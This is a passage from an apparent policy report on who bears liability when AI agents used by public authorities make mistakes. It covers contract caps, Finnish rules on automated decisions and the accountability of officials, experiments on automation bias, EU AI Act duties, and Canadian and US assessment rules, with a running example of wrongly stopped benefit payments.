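Liability caps at different points in the supply chain can leave a smaller company with a loss it did not cause. Suppose an authority can recover €300,000 from its supplier. The supplier pays a model company €40,000 a year and can recover no more than one year's fees from it. If a fault in the model caused the whole error, the supplier still bears €260,000.

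In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal bodies a year's access to their products for $1. A liability cap based only on that fee would be $1. Governments can negotiate different terms, and some standard terms do not bind them. For instance, US federal officials generally cannot agree to an open-ended indemnity for a supplier, because it might commit money that Congress has not approved. But the US government's standard clause for buying commercial products has long excluded suppliers' liability for consequential losses from defects in accepted goods.

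European authorities can use a set of model clauses for buying AI, which a group of public buyers updated in March 2025 with the Commission's support. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The high-risk version requires the supplier to manage risks, keep records and help the authority explain the system's output, but leaves liability to the main contract. An authority that negotiates nothing beyond these clauses could be unable to recover most of the cost of a mistake from the supplier, even if the mistake is well documented.

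Refusing any cap on liability might deter small suppliers, who cannot insure an unlimited risk. A sensible contract would base the cap on the harm the agent could do, not on the agent's price. An agent that can stop 4,000 benefit payments needs a much higher cap than one that books meeting rooms, even if both cost €100,000 a year.

### Contractors' protection in the United States

American suppliers may also have the defence that they were working for the government. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor building dikes in the Missouri River had washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out work that the government had validly authorised.

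The defence does not cover a contractor that ignores the government's instructions. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court denied the defence to a marketing company accused of sending Navy recruitment texts to people who had not agreed to receive them. The Navy had told the company to contact only people who had agreed.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court made the *Yearsley* defence less useful for ending a case early. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, detainees said the company running their immigration detention centre had forced them to work. The Court held that *Yearsley* offers a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial. A contractor whose *Yearsley* defence is rejected before trial must therefore generally wait for a final judgment to appeal.

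*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects suppliers of equipment with a faulty design. A Marine helicopter co-pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch had been impossible to open under water. The US Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. The Court wanted to prevent claims against suppliers from being used to challenge choices for which the government itself is immune. Courts disagree about whether the rule extends beyond military equipment.

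The Supreme Court limited this reasoning in *Hencely v. Fluor* in April 2026. A suicide bomber who worked for a contractor had injured a soldier at a US base in Afghanistan. The Court let the soldier's claim against the contractor proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about.

These defences suit fixed-rule software better than AI agents. If officials specify an unlawful formula and a company programs it exactly, the company has a good argument that it did what the government wanted. Officials who buy an AI agent do not approve each step it might take. The more freedom the agent has, the harder it is for the supplier to blame a particular mistake on the government's instructions.

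A family may lose even if the supplier has no such defence, because courts in many American states do not allow strangers to sue for negligence over purely financial losses.

### The benefits example

The 4,000 households cannot recover their €4.8 million from the supplier under the Product Liability Directive, even if the agent was defective, because these losses are purely financial. If 20 parents also developed medically recognised depression and each lost a further €5,000 in treatment costs and wages, they could claim €100,000 in total without proving that the supplier was careless. The €300,000 cap in the supplier's contract would not limit their claims. They would still have to show that the agent lacked the safety the public can expect, and that this caused their illness.

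The AI Liability Directive would have let the households ask a court for the logs and test reports. If these showed that the supplier had breached the AI Act's accuracy rules, the court might have presumed that the breach caused the misreading. National law would still have had to allow compensation for financial loss. Estonian law usually does so only if the supplier broke a law meant to protect people from such losses or intentionally did wrong. The households could argue that the AI Act is such a law because it treats benefit systems as high-risk on the ground that people depend on the money, but no court had settled this.

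A strict liability rule for operators would help more if it covered financial loss and did not cap compensation at a low amount. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal for such a rule, which Bertolini discusses, limited compensation for certain economic losses to €1 million for a single operation of an AI system, however many people it harmed. If a court treated the agent's whole run as one operation, the households would have to share that €1 million.

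Under Estonia's current rules, the authority would probably owe the households €3.6 million for their direct losses. With the cap, it could recover €300,000 from the supplier, and taxpayers would cover the remaining €3.3 million. With an uncapped indemnity, the authority could claim the full €3.6 million, but a small supplier without insurance might go bankrupt before paying.

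## Officials who approve or supervise AI agents

An official who approves an AI agent may never see any of its decisions. When the agent wrongly stops a benefit or refuses a permit, the people harmed often want to know which person was responsible, even if the authority compensates them. But no official made the decision, so it is not obvious what a named official would be accountable for.

Officials can most easily be held responsible for their own conduct, such as approving an agent without reading the test results or ignoring a month of complaints about it. Punishing an official for the agent's decision itself is much harder to justify, because the official may have had no chance to prevent it. Finland has had to address this problem in unusual detail because its constitution leaves little room for official decisions for which nobody is responsible.

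### Why Finland would not just name a boss

Section 118 of Finland's constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone harmed by an official's unlawful act or omission can demand that a court punish the official, and can claim damages from the public body or the official under ordinary statutes. An official who presents a case for someone else to decide shares responsibility for the decision, unless they record a dissent.

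Finnish authorities automated millions of decisions without a general law allowing it. In 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found the Tax Administration's automated procedure unlawful. The tax authority had appointed "process owners" to plan, develop and monitor its procedures, but their duties were so general that it was unclear what they were personally liable for. This history comes from the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill that led to the present rules.

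The government had meanwhile tried a simpler solution for immigration cases by making the director-general of the Immigration Service responsible for every automated decision. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected this as illusory and artificial. It was unclear which acts the director-general would be answering for, or whether a court could hold them liable for decisions they had no direct control over. The same objection could apply to the Albanian decree that made the prime minister responsible for Diella. The committee had also found that relying on the experts who write a system's rules was not enough, because they were only indirectly responsible for any particular decision.

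Kela, which pays most Finnish benefits, argued that its documentation always showed which unit and employee were responsible. The Chancellor of Justice, who supervises the legality of official acts, was not satisfied. He warned that the causal chain from one employee's act to the harm could become so thin and branched that holding anyone liable, especially under criminal law, would be practically impossible.

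The government concluded that the law must first create specific duties, which seems right because officials can only neglect duties they have been given. If the law requires a particular official to check a system's rules, the check is an official act and section 118 can apply to it.

### The deployment decision

Two acts of March 2023 put this idea into practice and took effect that May. The first, Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), determines which decisions an authority may automate. The authority may let software decide a matter if it needs no case-by-case assessment or if an official has already made that assessment. For example, once an official has found that a claimant had good reason to leave a job, software may work out the payment.

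In both situations, the software must follow "processing rules", which the law defines as rules that a person drew up in advance. Software must not decide a request to review an automated decision. Individuals must be able to ask for a review free of charge, unless the authority has given them what they applied for and nobody else is affected.

The second act, Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023), requires an authority to document how it divides the duties among its staff. The authority must also write down the processing rules clearly enough to prove they are lawful, including how the system avoids discrimination, investigates each case and gives reasons. The document names the person who approved it, who must check that its content complies with the law.

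The authority must appoint someone responsible for quality assurance before launch, and someone responsible for monitoring quality and handling errors afterwards. If they discover an error that could affect decisions, the authority must correct it without delay and record its consequences.

Before using the system, the authority issues a formal deployment decision and publishes it on its website. The decision sets out the legal grounds, lists the supporting documents and states who made it. A change that calls for a fresh assessment requires a new deployment decision. The authority must tell everyone who receives an automated decision that software made it and where to find the deployment decision. Työmarkkinatori, the state's online job market, publishes a deployment decision for the statements on unemployment security that its system issues when a job search starts or ends.

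For at least five years after each automated decision, the authority must be able to show which rules the software applied and at which stages a person took part. That is ten times the six-month minimum for logs under the EU's AI Act.

Suppose a student loses financial aid because a program counts a scholarship as wages. Her lawyer can find out who approved that rule, who was responsible for testing it, and when the person in charge of errors first learned of the problem. The lawyer no longer has to look for those responsible among everyone who worked on the system. These people are not necessarily to blame, since the approver, for example, may have relied on a reasonable reading of the law.

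A weakness of the act is that it does not require the appointed official to have the power to delay a launch, so an authority could appoint a junior official who lacks it.

### What Finland may change for AI agents

An AI agent that chooses its own steps does not follow rules that a person wrote in advance. The Finnish Ministry of Justice's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025) confirms that, in practice, people read current law as ruling out decisions by AI systems that operate more or less autonomously. Traficom, the transport and communications authority, says it does not use learning AI in its automated decisions.

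That may change, because the government has promised in its programme to enable automated decisions made with AI, although an earlier official project found that few authorities had a concrete need for them. On 10 December 2025 the ministry began a study of the legal conditions for using AI at every stage of a case, from application to final decision. An interim report is due by the end of 2026. The study runs until the end of 2027, and the ministry will consider only afterwards whether to draft legislation.

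In March 2026, Meritähti (2026), a specialist at the ministry, sent Estonia's justice ministry questions about its bill on automated decisions. The Finnish Government (2026) wants a separate bill on automated advice to take effect on 1 January 2027. That bill covers how authorities guide people, not how they decide cases.

If Finland allows AI agents, officials will need something other than processing rules to approve, perhaps the agent's tools, data and error rate in tests. An official could then be accountable for having accepted, say, two wrong decisions in every thousand. This would be a big step for Finland, because the official would know in advance that some decisions would be unlawful. According to the 2022 bill, it may be harder to ensure that every decision is lawful when the software works with probabilities.

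An authority faces much lighter rules if AI only drafts decisions for officials to finish. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, explains that drafts its system prepares for an official do not count as automated decision-making. If an AI agent wrote such drafts, the 2023 acts would not require the authority to make a deployment decision or have someone responsible for quality control. The main protection left under those acts would be the official who signs the decision.

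### The case for a signature on every decision

One reason to require an official's signature is that the official can notice a letter in the file that the software ignored, and refuse to sign. Someone about to lose their home may also reasonably want a person to have considered their case beforehand, which Estonia's right to ask for contact with a person doesn't guarantee. Under a constitution like Finland's, a signature also removes any doubt about who performed the official act.

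Michigan's MiDAS system offers some evidence that staff involvement reduces errors, because its fraud findings were wrong much less often when staff had taken part. But staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference.

These arguments assume that the official examines the case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who monitor and step in when something looks wrong. People "over the loop" set objectives and review overall results. An official who signs each decision without examining it is formally in the loop but may provide less oversight than a colleague who checks the monthly figures.

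### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over at an especially difficult moment.

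An Uber crash in Arizona shows how blame can fall on the human operator. In 2018 one of the company's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the blame because she had not been watching the road. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving tests and had cut the crew from two people to one.

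Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. In a 2022 article, he concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty software, because the promise of a human check reassures people. Green wants authorities to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before a democratic body approves its use.

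His second point holds even if some officials are excellent reviewers, because an authority can promise oversight without checking whether its own staff review well. His first point depends on the experimental results, which are more mixed than critics of human oversight sometimes suggest.

### What experiments on reviewers have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged fictional teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

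In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the human expert's. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept an unfavorable prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from software or a person.

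The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The two researchers think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, and if they are right, this effect may fade.

The experiments on automation bias compared trust in software with trust in experts, so finding no automation bias does not mean that reviewers catch mistakes. If 40% of reviewers follow a wrong algorithm and 40% follow a wrong expert, the comparison shows no difference, even though 40% of the reviewers in each case approved a mistake.

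The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If an official in a benefits office can approve an agent's proposal with one click but must write three paragraphs to reject it, the screen's designer has given the official a reason to approve it.

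Skill and training seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found none used experts doing tasks that matched their work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public. An experienced benefits officer would probably also do better than an online worker, though none of these experiments shows how the officer would perform after reviewing hundreds of files in a week.

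In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested their software with officials in Colorado who decide unemployment claims. The software suggested follow-up topics and drafted questions for claimants and employers, which the officials could edit or delete. The officials rated it highly, and its results were substantially better than those in historical cases. But in a randomised trial on real past claims, officials who used it worked no better or faster than those who didn't, although their work may have been more consistent. The trial tested help with questions, not the ability to catch a wrong decision, but it suggests that an authority shouldn't treat its staff's enthusiasm for software as proof that they work well with it.

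Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. How often officials overrule an agent is a poor measure of oversight, because they may be overruling it when it is right. A better test is to add files with known errors to the queue and count how many the officials catch, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanners.

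The AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Being aware of it won't help officials much if they have no time to review the case file.

### How long a reviewer would have

The Finnish government's 2022 bill lists how many decisions authorities were already automating each year. If an official worked 1,600 hours a year and spent all of them reviewing these decisions, the official would have the following time for each one.

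| Automated decisions | Number a year | Time per case with 10 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 10 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Tax Administration decisions | 14.5 million | 4 seconds | About 1,510 |
| Vehicle tax assessments | 7.3 million | 8 seconds | About 760 |
| Basic unemployment allowance stopped or adjusted | 200,000 | Just under 5 minutes | About 21 |
| General housing allowance stopped | 70,000 | Nearly 14 minutes | About 7 |

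Nobody can meaningfully sign 14.5 million tax decisions a year, but the figures for benefits suggest that human review is sometimes affordable, contrary to a common claim. Seven or eight officials could spend ten minutes on every decision to stop a housing allowance, which is little work compared with the harm a wrong decision can do. An authority could reserve human review for decisions that take something away from people and let software make the rest.

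A ten-minute review is enough only if the official uses it to look at the original documents. An official who reads only the agent's summary will miss any error that the summary repeats. Checking the agent's work properly may therefore take nearly as long as deciding the case from scratch, which would reduce the savings that justified buying the agent.

Boredom is another problem. If the agent is wrong in one case out of 200, an official who reviews 48 cases in an eight-hour day will encounter an error about once every four days. In between, every careful check confirms that the agent was right, and a manager may start to ask why the checks take so long.

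### Discipline, prosecution and damages

A public authority can warn, demote or dismiss an official who approves decisions without reading them. Discipline requires less proof than a criminal conviction, but the authority is judging a situation it helped to create. If it set a target of 300 approvals a day, it has an interest in blaming the official rather than the target.

Under Finland's criminal code, an official commits an offence by breaching an official duty, intentionally or through carelessness, unless the breach is minor overall. The duty must be based on provisions or regulations, which is another reason the 2023 legislation specifies who must do what. Only a natural person can bear this liability. The legislation also extended this liability to public employees who are not formally officials, except that a court cannot remove them from office.

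Other countries tend to require more than carelessness for a criminal conviction. English courts confined the common-law offence of misconduct in public office to wilful neglect or misconduct serious enough to abuse the public's trust. Dutch prosecutors declined in January 2021 to open a criminal investigation into the childcare benefits scandal, and Australia's anti-corruption commission found two Robodebt officials corrupt but did not refer them to prosecutors. If a rule requires knowledge or intent, it would be very hard to convict an official who never asked for an AI agent to be tested. The Finnish offence could cover such an official if asking for the test was their duty.

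Damages are the least likely personal sanction. A Finnish official owes nothing for slight carelessness and otherwise owes only a reasonable sum, based on factors such as the size of the loss and the official's position. The injured person normally gets compensation from the public body, without having to show which official was at fault. The public body may then try to recover some of the money from the official, but courts usually reduce the amount.

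American law looks harsher because people can sue police officers personally for violating their civil rights, but the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money that claimants recovered. Her 2014 article, *Police Indemnification*, used records from 44 of the country's largest police forces and 37 smaller ones for 2006 to 2011. Officers in her study paid none of the punitive damages that juries awarded against them.

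In the 44 large cities, only about 40 police officers paid anything, and few of them paid more than $5,000, according to Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014). New York City accounted for 34 of the cases, and the median payment there was $2,125. The only New York officer who paid an entire settlement, $16,500, was off duty when his dog attacked someone.

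Schwartz studied police officers, and nobody has collected comparable figures for officials who approve software. There is little reason to expect these officials to pay more than police officers do, because they are further from the harm than an officer who makes an arrest, and an AI agent's mistake can cost far more than any of them could afford.

### The fear of signing

Opponents of personal liability usually argue that it would make officials timid. American courts justify officials' immunity from many damages claims partly on the grounds that liability would deter talented people from public service, according to SCOTUSblog, which contrasts that argument with Schwartz's findings. If the government nearly always pays, officials have little reason to fear financial ruin. But they may still fear years of litigation, an internal inquiry or being named in the newspaper.

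Italians call this problem *paura della firma*, or fear of signing. Under a temporary rule Italy introduced in 2020, officials were liable to the treasury for harmful actions only if they acted with intent, but were still liable for gross negligence if they failed to act. The rule was meant to make doing nothing the riskier choice. In 2024 Italy went further and abolished the crime of abuse of office.

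Fear of blame could make officials too reluctant to use AI agents or too willing to defer to them. A manager might refuse a tool that would process claims faster and with fewer mistakes, because nobody gets punished for delays caused by the old system. A reviewer might approve everything the agent recommends, because she can blame the software if it is wrong but would bear all the blame herself if she wrongly overruled it.

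The fear is a good argument against vague liability for whatever an agent does, but a weaker one against punishing officials who skip a clearly defined check. An official who knows which tests to order, orders them and records the results has a defence. The law could also protect reviewers who stop a doubtful decision in good faith, so that agreeing with the agent is no longer the safest choice.

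### The benefits example

Under current Finnish law, the authority could not have let the agent stop benefits by itself, because the agent did not follow rules that a person had written in advance. But it could have let the agent draft the decisions and had officials sign them. Five officials working one 40-hour week on the 4,000 files would have had three minutes for each file.

An official who only compared the two numbers on the screen, a monthly income of €18,000 and a far lower limit, would have signed. Another might have wondered why a household on a means-tested benefit was earning €216,000 a year. The five officials had 800 files each, so at least one would probably have noticed such an implausible income and stopped the whole batch. They would have been much less likely to notice if the agent had counted a single holiday bonus as regular pay.

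The case against the official who approved the deployment depends on what their job required, because they did not stop anyone's benefit themselves. If a written rule required them to have the agent tested on real files and they did not, the authority could discipline them. In Finland a prosecutor might also charge them with a negligent breach of duty, and the breach would be hard to call minor because it harmed 4,000 households. A court would not make them pay the full €4.8 million loss, and even a €5,000 contribution would cover only about 0.1% of it.

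If no rule required a test, punishing this official would make them a moral crumple zone. The households would do better to demand an explanation from whoever decided that the authority could launch an untested agent with power over people's income.

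## Checks required before deployment

An authority that launches an untested AI agent may break the law before the agent has harmed anyone. The EU, Canada and the United States all require public bodies to assess some AI systems before using them. The most important of the EU's rules, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, will not apply until December 2027, or later for some older systems.

### Public uses that count as high-risk

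Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses. Apart from benefits, those that matter most to public authorities are policing, asylum and visa applications, admission to schools and universities, hiring, and the work of the courts. The list is exhaustive and does not include building permits or ordinary tax assessments, so an agent could assess income tax for a whole country without being classed as high-risk.

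An authority cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by having an official approve its output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, state that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Finland's rules are looser on this point because they require no deployment decision for an agent that only drafts decisions.

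A supplier can exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming post. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their economic situation. An agent that works out whether a household is poor enough for a benefit is doing almost exactly this kind of evaluation.

Dividing the work among several agents does not help either. If one agent reads pay slips, another adds up the income and a third drafts the decision, the European Commission would treat the three as a single system.

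### What suppliers and authorities must do

The supplier of a high-risk system must look for and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test the system against metrics it chose in advance. It must also document the system, build in logging, and design it so that people can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The supplier then declares that the system complies. No outside assessor has to confirm this for a benefits agent, because among the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometric systems may need one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives assessors a category that includes "Agentic AI" but does not change this.

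The authority must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, stop using it if it presents a serious risk, and tell the people affected that the system is in use. It must also register its use in an EU database, and may not use a system that the supplier has failed to register. Most of the database will be public, but not the entries on policing, migration and border control.

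Before first use, a public authority must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment has to describe how and how often the authority will use the system, which groups it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the authority will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The authority sends the result to a national supervisor but doesn't have to wait for approval. Since July, the authority may include parts of the data protection assessment it already has to write, and the Commission's AI Office will supply a questionnaire. Both save work but also make it easier to complete the assessment without thinking much about the particular agent.

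### Agents built on general-purpose models

An authority can become a supplier without intending to. If a ministry subscribes to a general office assistant and one of its departments sets it up to check housing benefit claims, the ministry has turned a general-purpose system into a high-risk one under the Act. It then takes on the supplier's duties, including technical documentation for software it did not write.

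In this situation, the July amendment requires the original company to share its documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The company has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many companies will presumably include this in their terms, and a ministry that finds such a clause should buy a different system.

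If a supplier builds the agent on another company's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs. The European Union also made a breach of either duty punishable by a fine.

If one company or group makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises the agent, with exceptions such as systems for the courts. National supervisors oversee other suppliers and the public authority that uses the agent. The AI Office and a national supervisor could therefore each open an investigation into the same faulty agent.

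### Dates and fines

| Date | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems on the Annex III list, including benefits systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Suppliers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The first two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were late. The European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), shows that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

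A system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the duties until August 2030 unless its design changes significantly. An authority that launches an agent in November 2027 could therefore gain 32 months, which is a reason to rush deployment just before the duties take effect. Agents change often, and a system may lose the exemption if its supplier replaces the underlying model, but the amendment does not define a significant change.

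Companies that breach the high-risk duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower amount is the limit. Each member state decides whether to fine its own authorities and how much, as it does under the GDPR. Germany generally does not fine public authorities under the GDPR, whereas the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 over its handling of childcare benefit applicants' data. Taxpayers paid that fine, and the money went back to the state. Supervisors can also order an authority to stop using a system, which is probably a more serious threat than a fine to a minister who has promised savings.

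### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government bases the required checks on a project's level of risk. Officials answer 65 questions about the project's risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about measures to reduce those risks, worth up to 77 points. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials deduct 15% from the risk score if the project earns at least 80% of the points in the second set. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the project at one of four levels.

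The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* determines what each level triggers. In its 2023 version, the main requirements were:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software may take it | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may take it | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must take it | The department's top official |
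| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must take it | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a benefits agent scores 90 points for risk, which is 53% of the maximum and makes it Level III. If the department earns 62 points for its safeguards, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the agent drops to Level II. The department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Rewarding good safeguards is reasonable, but some of the 62 points come from consultation and privacy work, which would not catch a misread pay slip.

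The instructions require officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance about a risk makes the project look safer. This is a poor rule for an agent built on another company's model, because officials may know very little about that model.

In some respects the Canadian rules are stricter than those elsewhere. They cover software that assists an official as well as software that decides. Departments must publish their assessments before launch, and if they use proprietary software, they must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. The Treasury Board enforces the rules internally and can discipline institutions and individuals. But the rules are government policy, not a statute, so someone who lost a benefit would have trouble suing over a missing assessment.

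### Federal rules in the United States

The main American rules are two memoranda that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The first covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It presumes that systems deciding on important federal benefits are high-impact. Before using such a system, a federal agency must test it in realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who oversee it and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum required agencies to stop using systems that did not meet these standards by April 2026.

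It also allows generous exceptions. A body's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if meeting it would seriously obstruct important work, and small pilots can be exempt. The officer may belong to the same organisation that wants to launch the agent.

The second memorandum, on purchasing, requires contracts to let the government carry out the checks on high-impact systems. Suppliers may not use non-public government data to train publicly available models without explicit consent. A further memorandum from December 2025 requires language models that the government buys to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

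None of these documents gives the public a right to sue. They could still matter in court because, under *Berkovitz*, the immunity for policy choices does not cover staff who skip a mandatory test. But a waiver looks like a policy choice, so a public body that waives the test may be harder to sue than one that skips it without a waiver.

### A framework written for agents

The European and Canadian rules mainly concern decisions. An agent can also do damage before it reaches a decision, for instance by deleting a record or sending a payment. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI deals with this risk more directly. The minister Josephine Teo launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

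The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises the framework's four parts as limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. In practice, an organisation should restrict the tools and data an agent can reach and require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. It should also test whether the agent uses its tools correctly and gives the right final answer, and release the agent gradually.

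Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI offers better advice for someone deploying an agent than most of the AI Act does. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. Singapore's regulator updated the framework in May 2026, four months after its launch. A legislature would struggle to revise a law that quickly, which is one argument for leaving such detail to guidance.

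### Estonia's push towards automation

Estonia has meanwhile given officials a reason to automate more. *Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process* (Lehtmets, 2026) describes an amendment to the government's rules for drafting laws, which the government planned to bring into force on 1 May 2026. Before writing a bill, a ministry would have to consider whether automation or AI could help solve the problem. If the law needed a new IT system, the ministry would also have to say whether that system could use AI.

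The answer may be no, and the amendment gives no method for deciding. Still, an official who must explain in writing why AI would not help may find it easier to suggest a use for it. This matters because Estonia's act on automated procedure requires a special law before software can take discretionary decisions, and ministries would now have to consider automation each time they draft one. Drafters should also have to state in the same memorandum what an error would cost and who would pay. The amendment adds "impact on digital society" to the effects they must assess, but that is too vague to guarantee an answer.

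### Whether authorities do the checks

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the AI Act's high-risk duties. Evidence from similar rules is discouraging.

The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI in 2024, and they reported 433 systems. Only about 5% of the systems were in the public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office examined 20 federal inventories of AI uses in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. In February 2024, the British government began requiring departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records by January 2025.

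By August 2024, Canada's federal police and departments including those for employment and transport had completed assessments, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024). Published assessments still number only in the dozens, while a federal register of November 2025 lists more than 400 AI systems. Many of those systems need no assessment because they take no part in decisions about people, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but outsiders cannot easily tell by how much.

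When an entry is missing, a person harmed by the system, or a journalist, has no document to start from, even though someone may have assessed the system. The Dutch audit's finding is the most worrying, because the childcare benefits scandal had given officials there good reason to be careful.

### From a skipped check to compensation

A breach of these rules can help an injured person prove fault. If the law required a test and the authority did not run it, a judge does not have to work out what a careful authority would have done. In a product liability claim, a court may presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule. Under Estonia's State Liability Act, an authority that skipped a compulsory assessment could hardly argue that it could not have prevented the damage even with full diligence.

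The claimant usually still has to show that the breach caused the loss. An authority that forgot to register its agent has broken the AI Act, but registration would not have corrected an error in anyone's recorded income. Failures in testing, data quality and oversight are much easier to link to a loss.

Proving compliance helps a defendant less than proving a breach helps a claimant. Compliance does not stop a court from annulling an unlawful decision, and under the Product Liability Directive it excuses a manufacturer only if obeying the law caused the defect. Where liability depends on fault, good records will help the defendant, but a court can still find that a careful authority would have done more than the legal minimum.

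Suppliers of benefits systems examine their own products, so if compliance were a full defence, they could avoid liability by relying on their own examination. A full defence might be fair if an independent body had examined the agent. Suppliers in general want one because it would let them predict their costs.

### The benefits example

If the authority launched the agent in 2026 and its design did not change significantly, the AI Act would require none of these checks until August 2030. The 4,000 households could not claim that the authority breached the Act by skipping them before then.

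Suppose instead that the launch was in January 2028. The supplier would have had to test the agent's accuracy, which would very likely have exposed the error. The fundamental-rights assessment probably would not have, since it identifies who might be harmed and does not require anyone to run the software. But it might have made the authority prepare for a wrongly stopped benefit, for example by continuing payments while a household complained, which could have prevented most of the evictions.

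If the supplier, a small company with a turnover of €10 million, had skipped the test, it would face a fine of at most €300,000, the same as the cap in its contract. The households would receive none of the fine. The breach would be most useful to them as evidence in their claim for the €4.8 million.

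## Which rules give reasons to build safer agents

Compensation comes too late for a family that has already lost its home. It protects other families only if the people who build and run AI agents expect to pay for mistakes and therefore take more care. Economists have a simple model of when this happens, but they developed it for drivers and factories, so it may not describe governments well.

### The economic model of accidents

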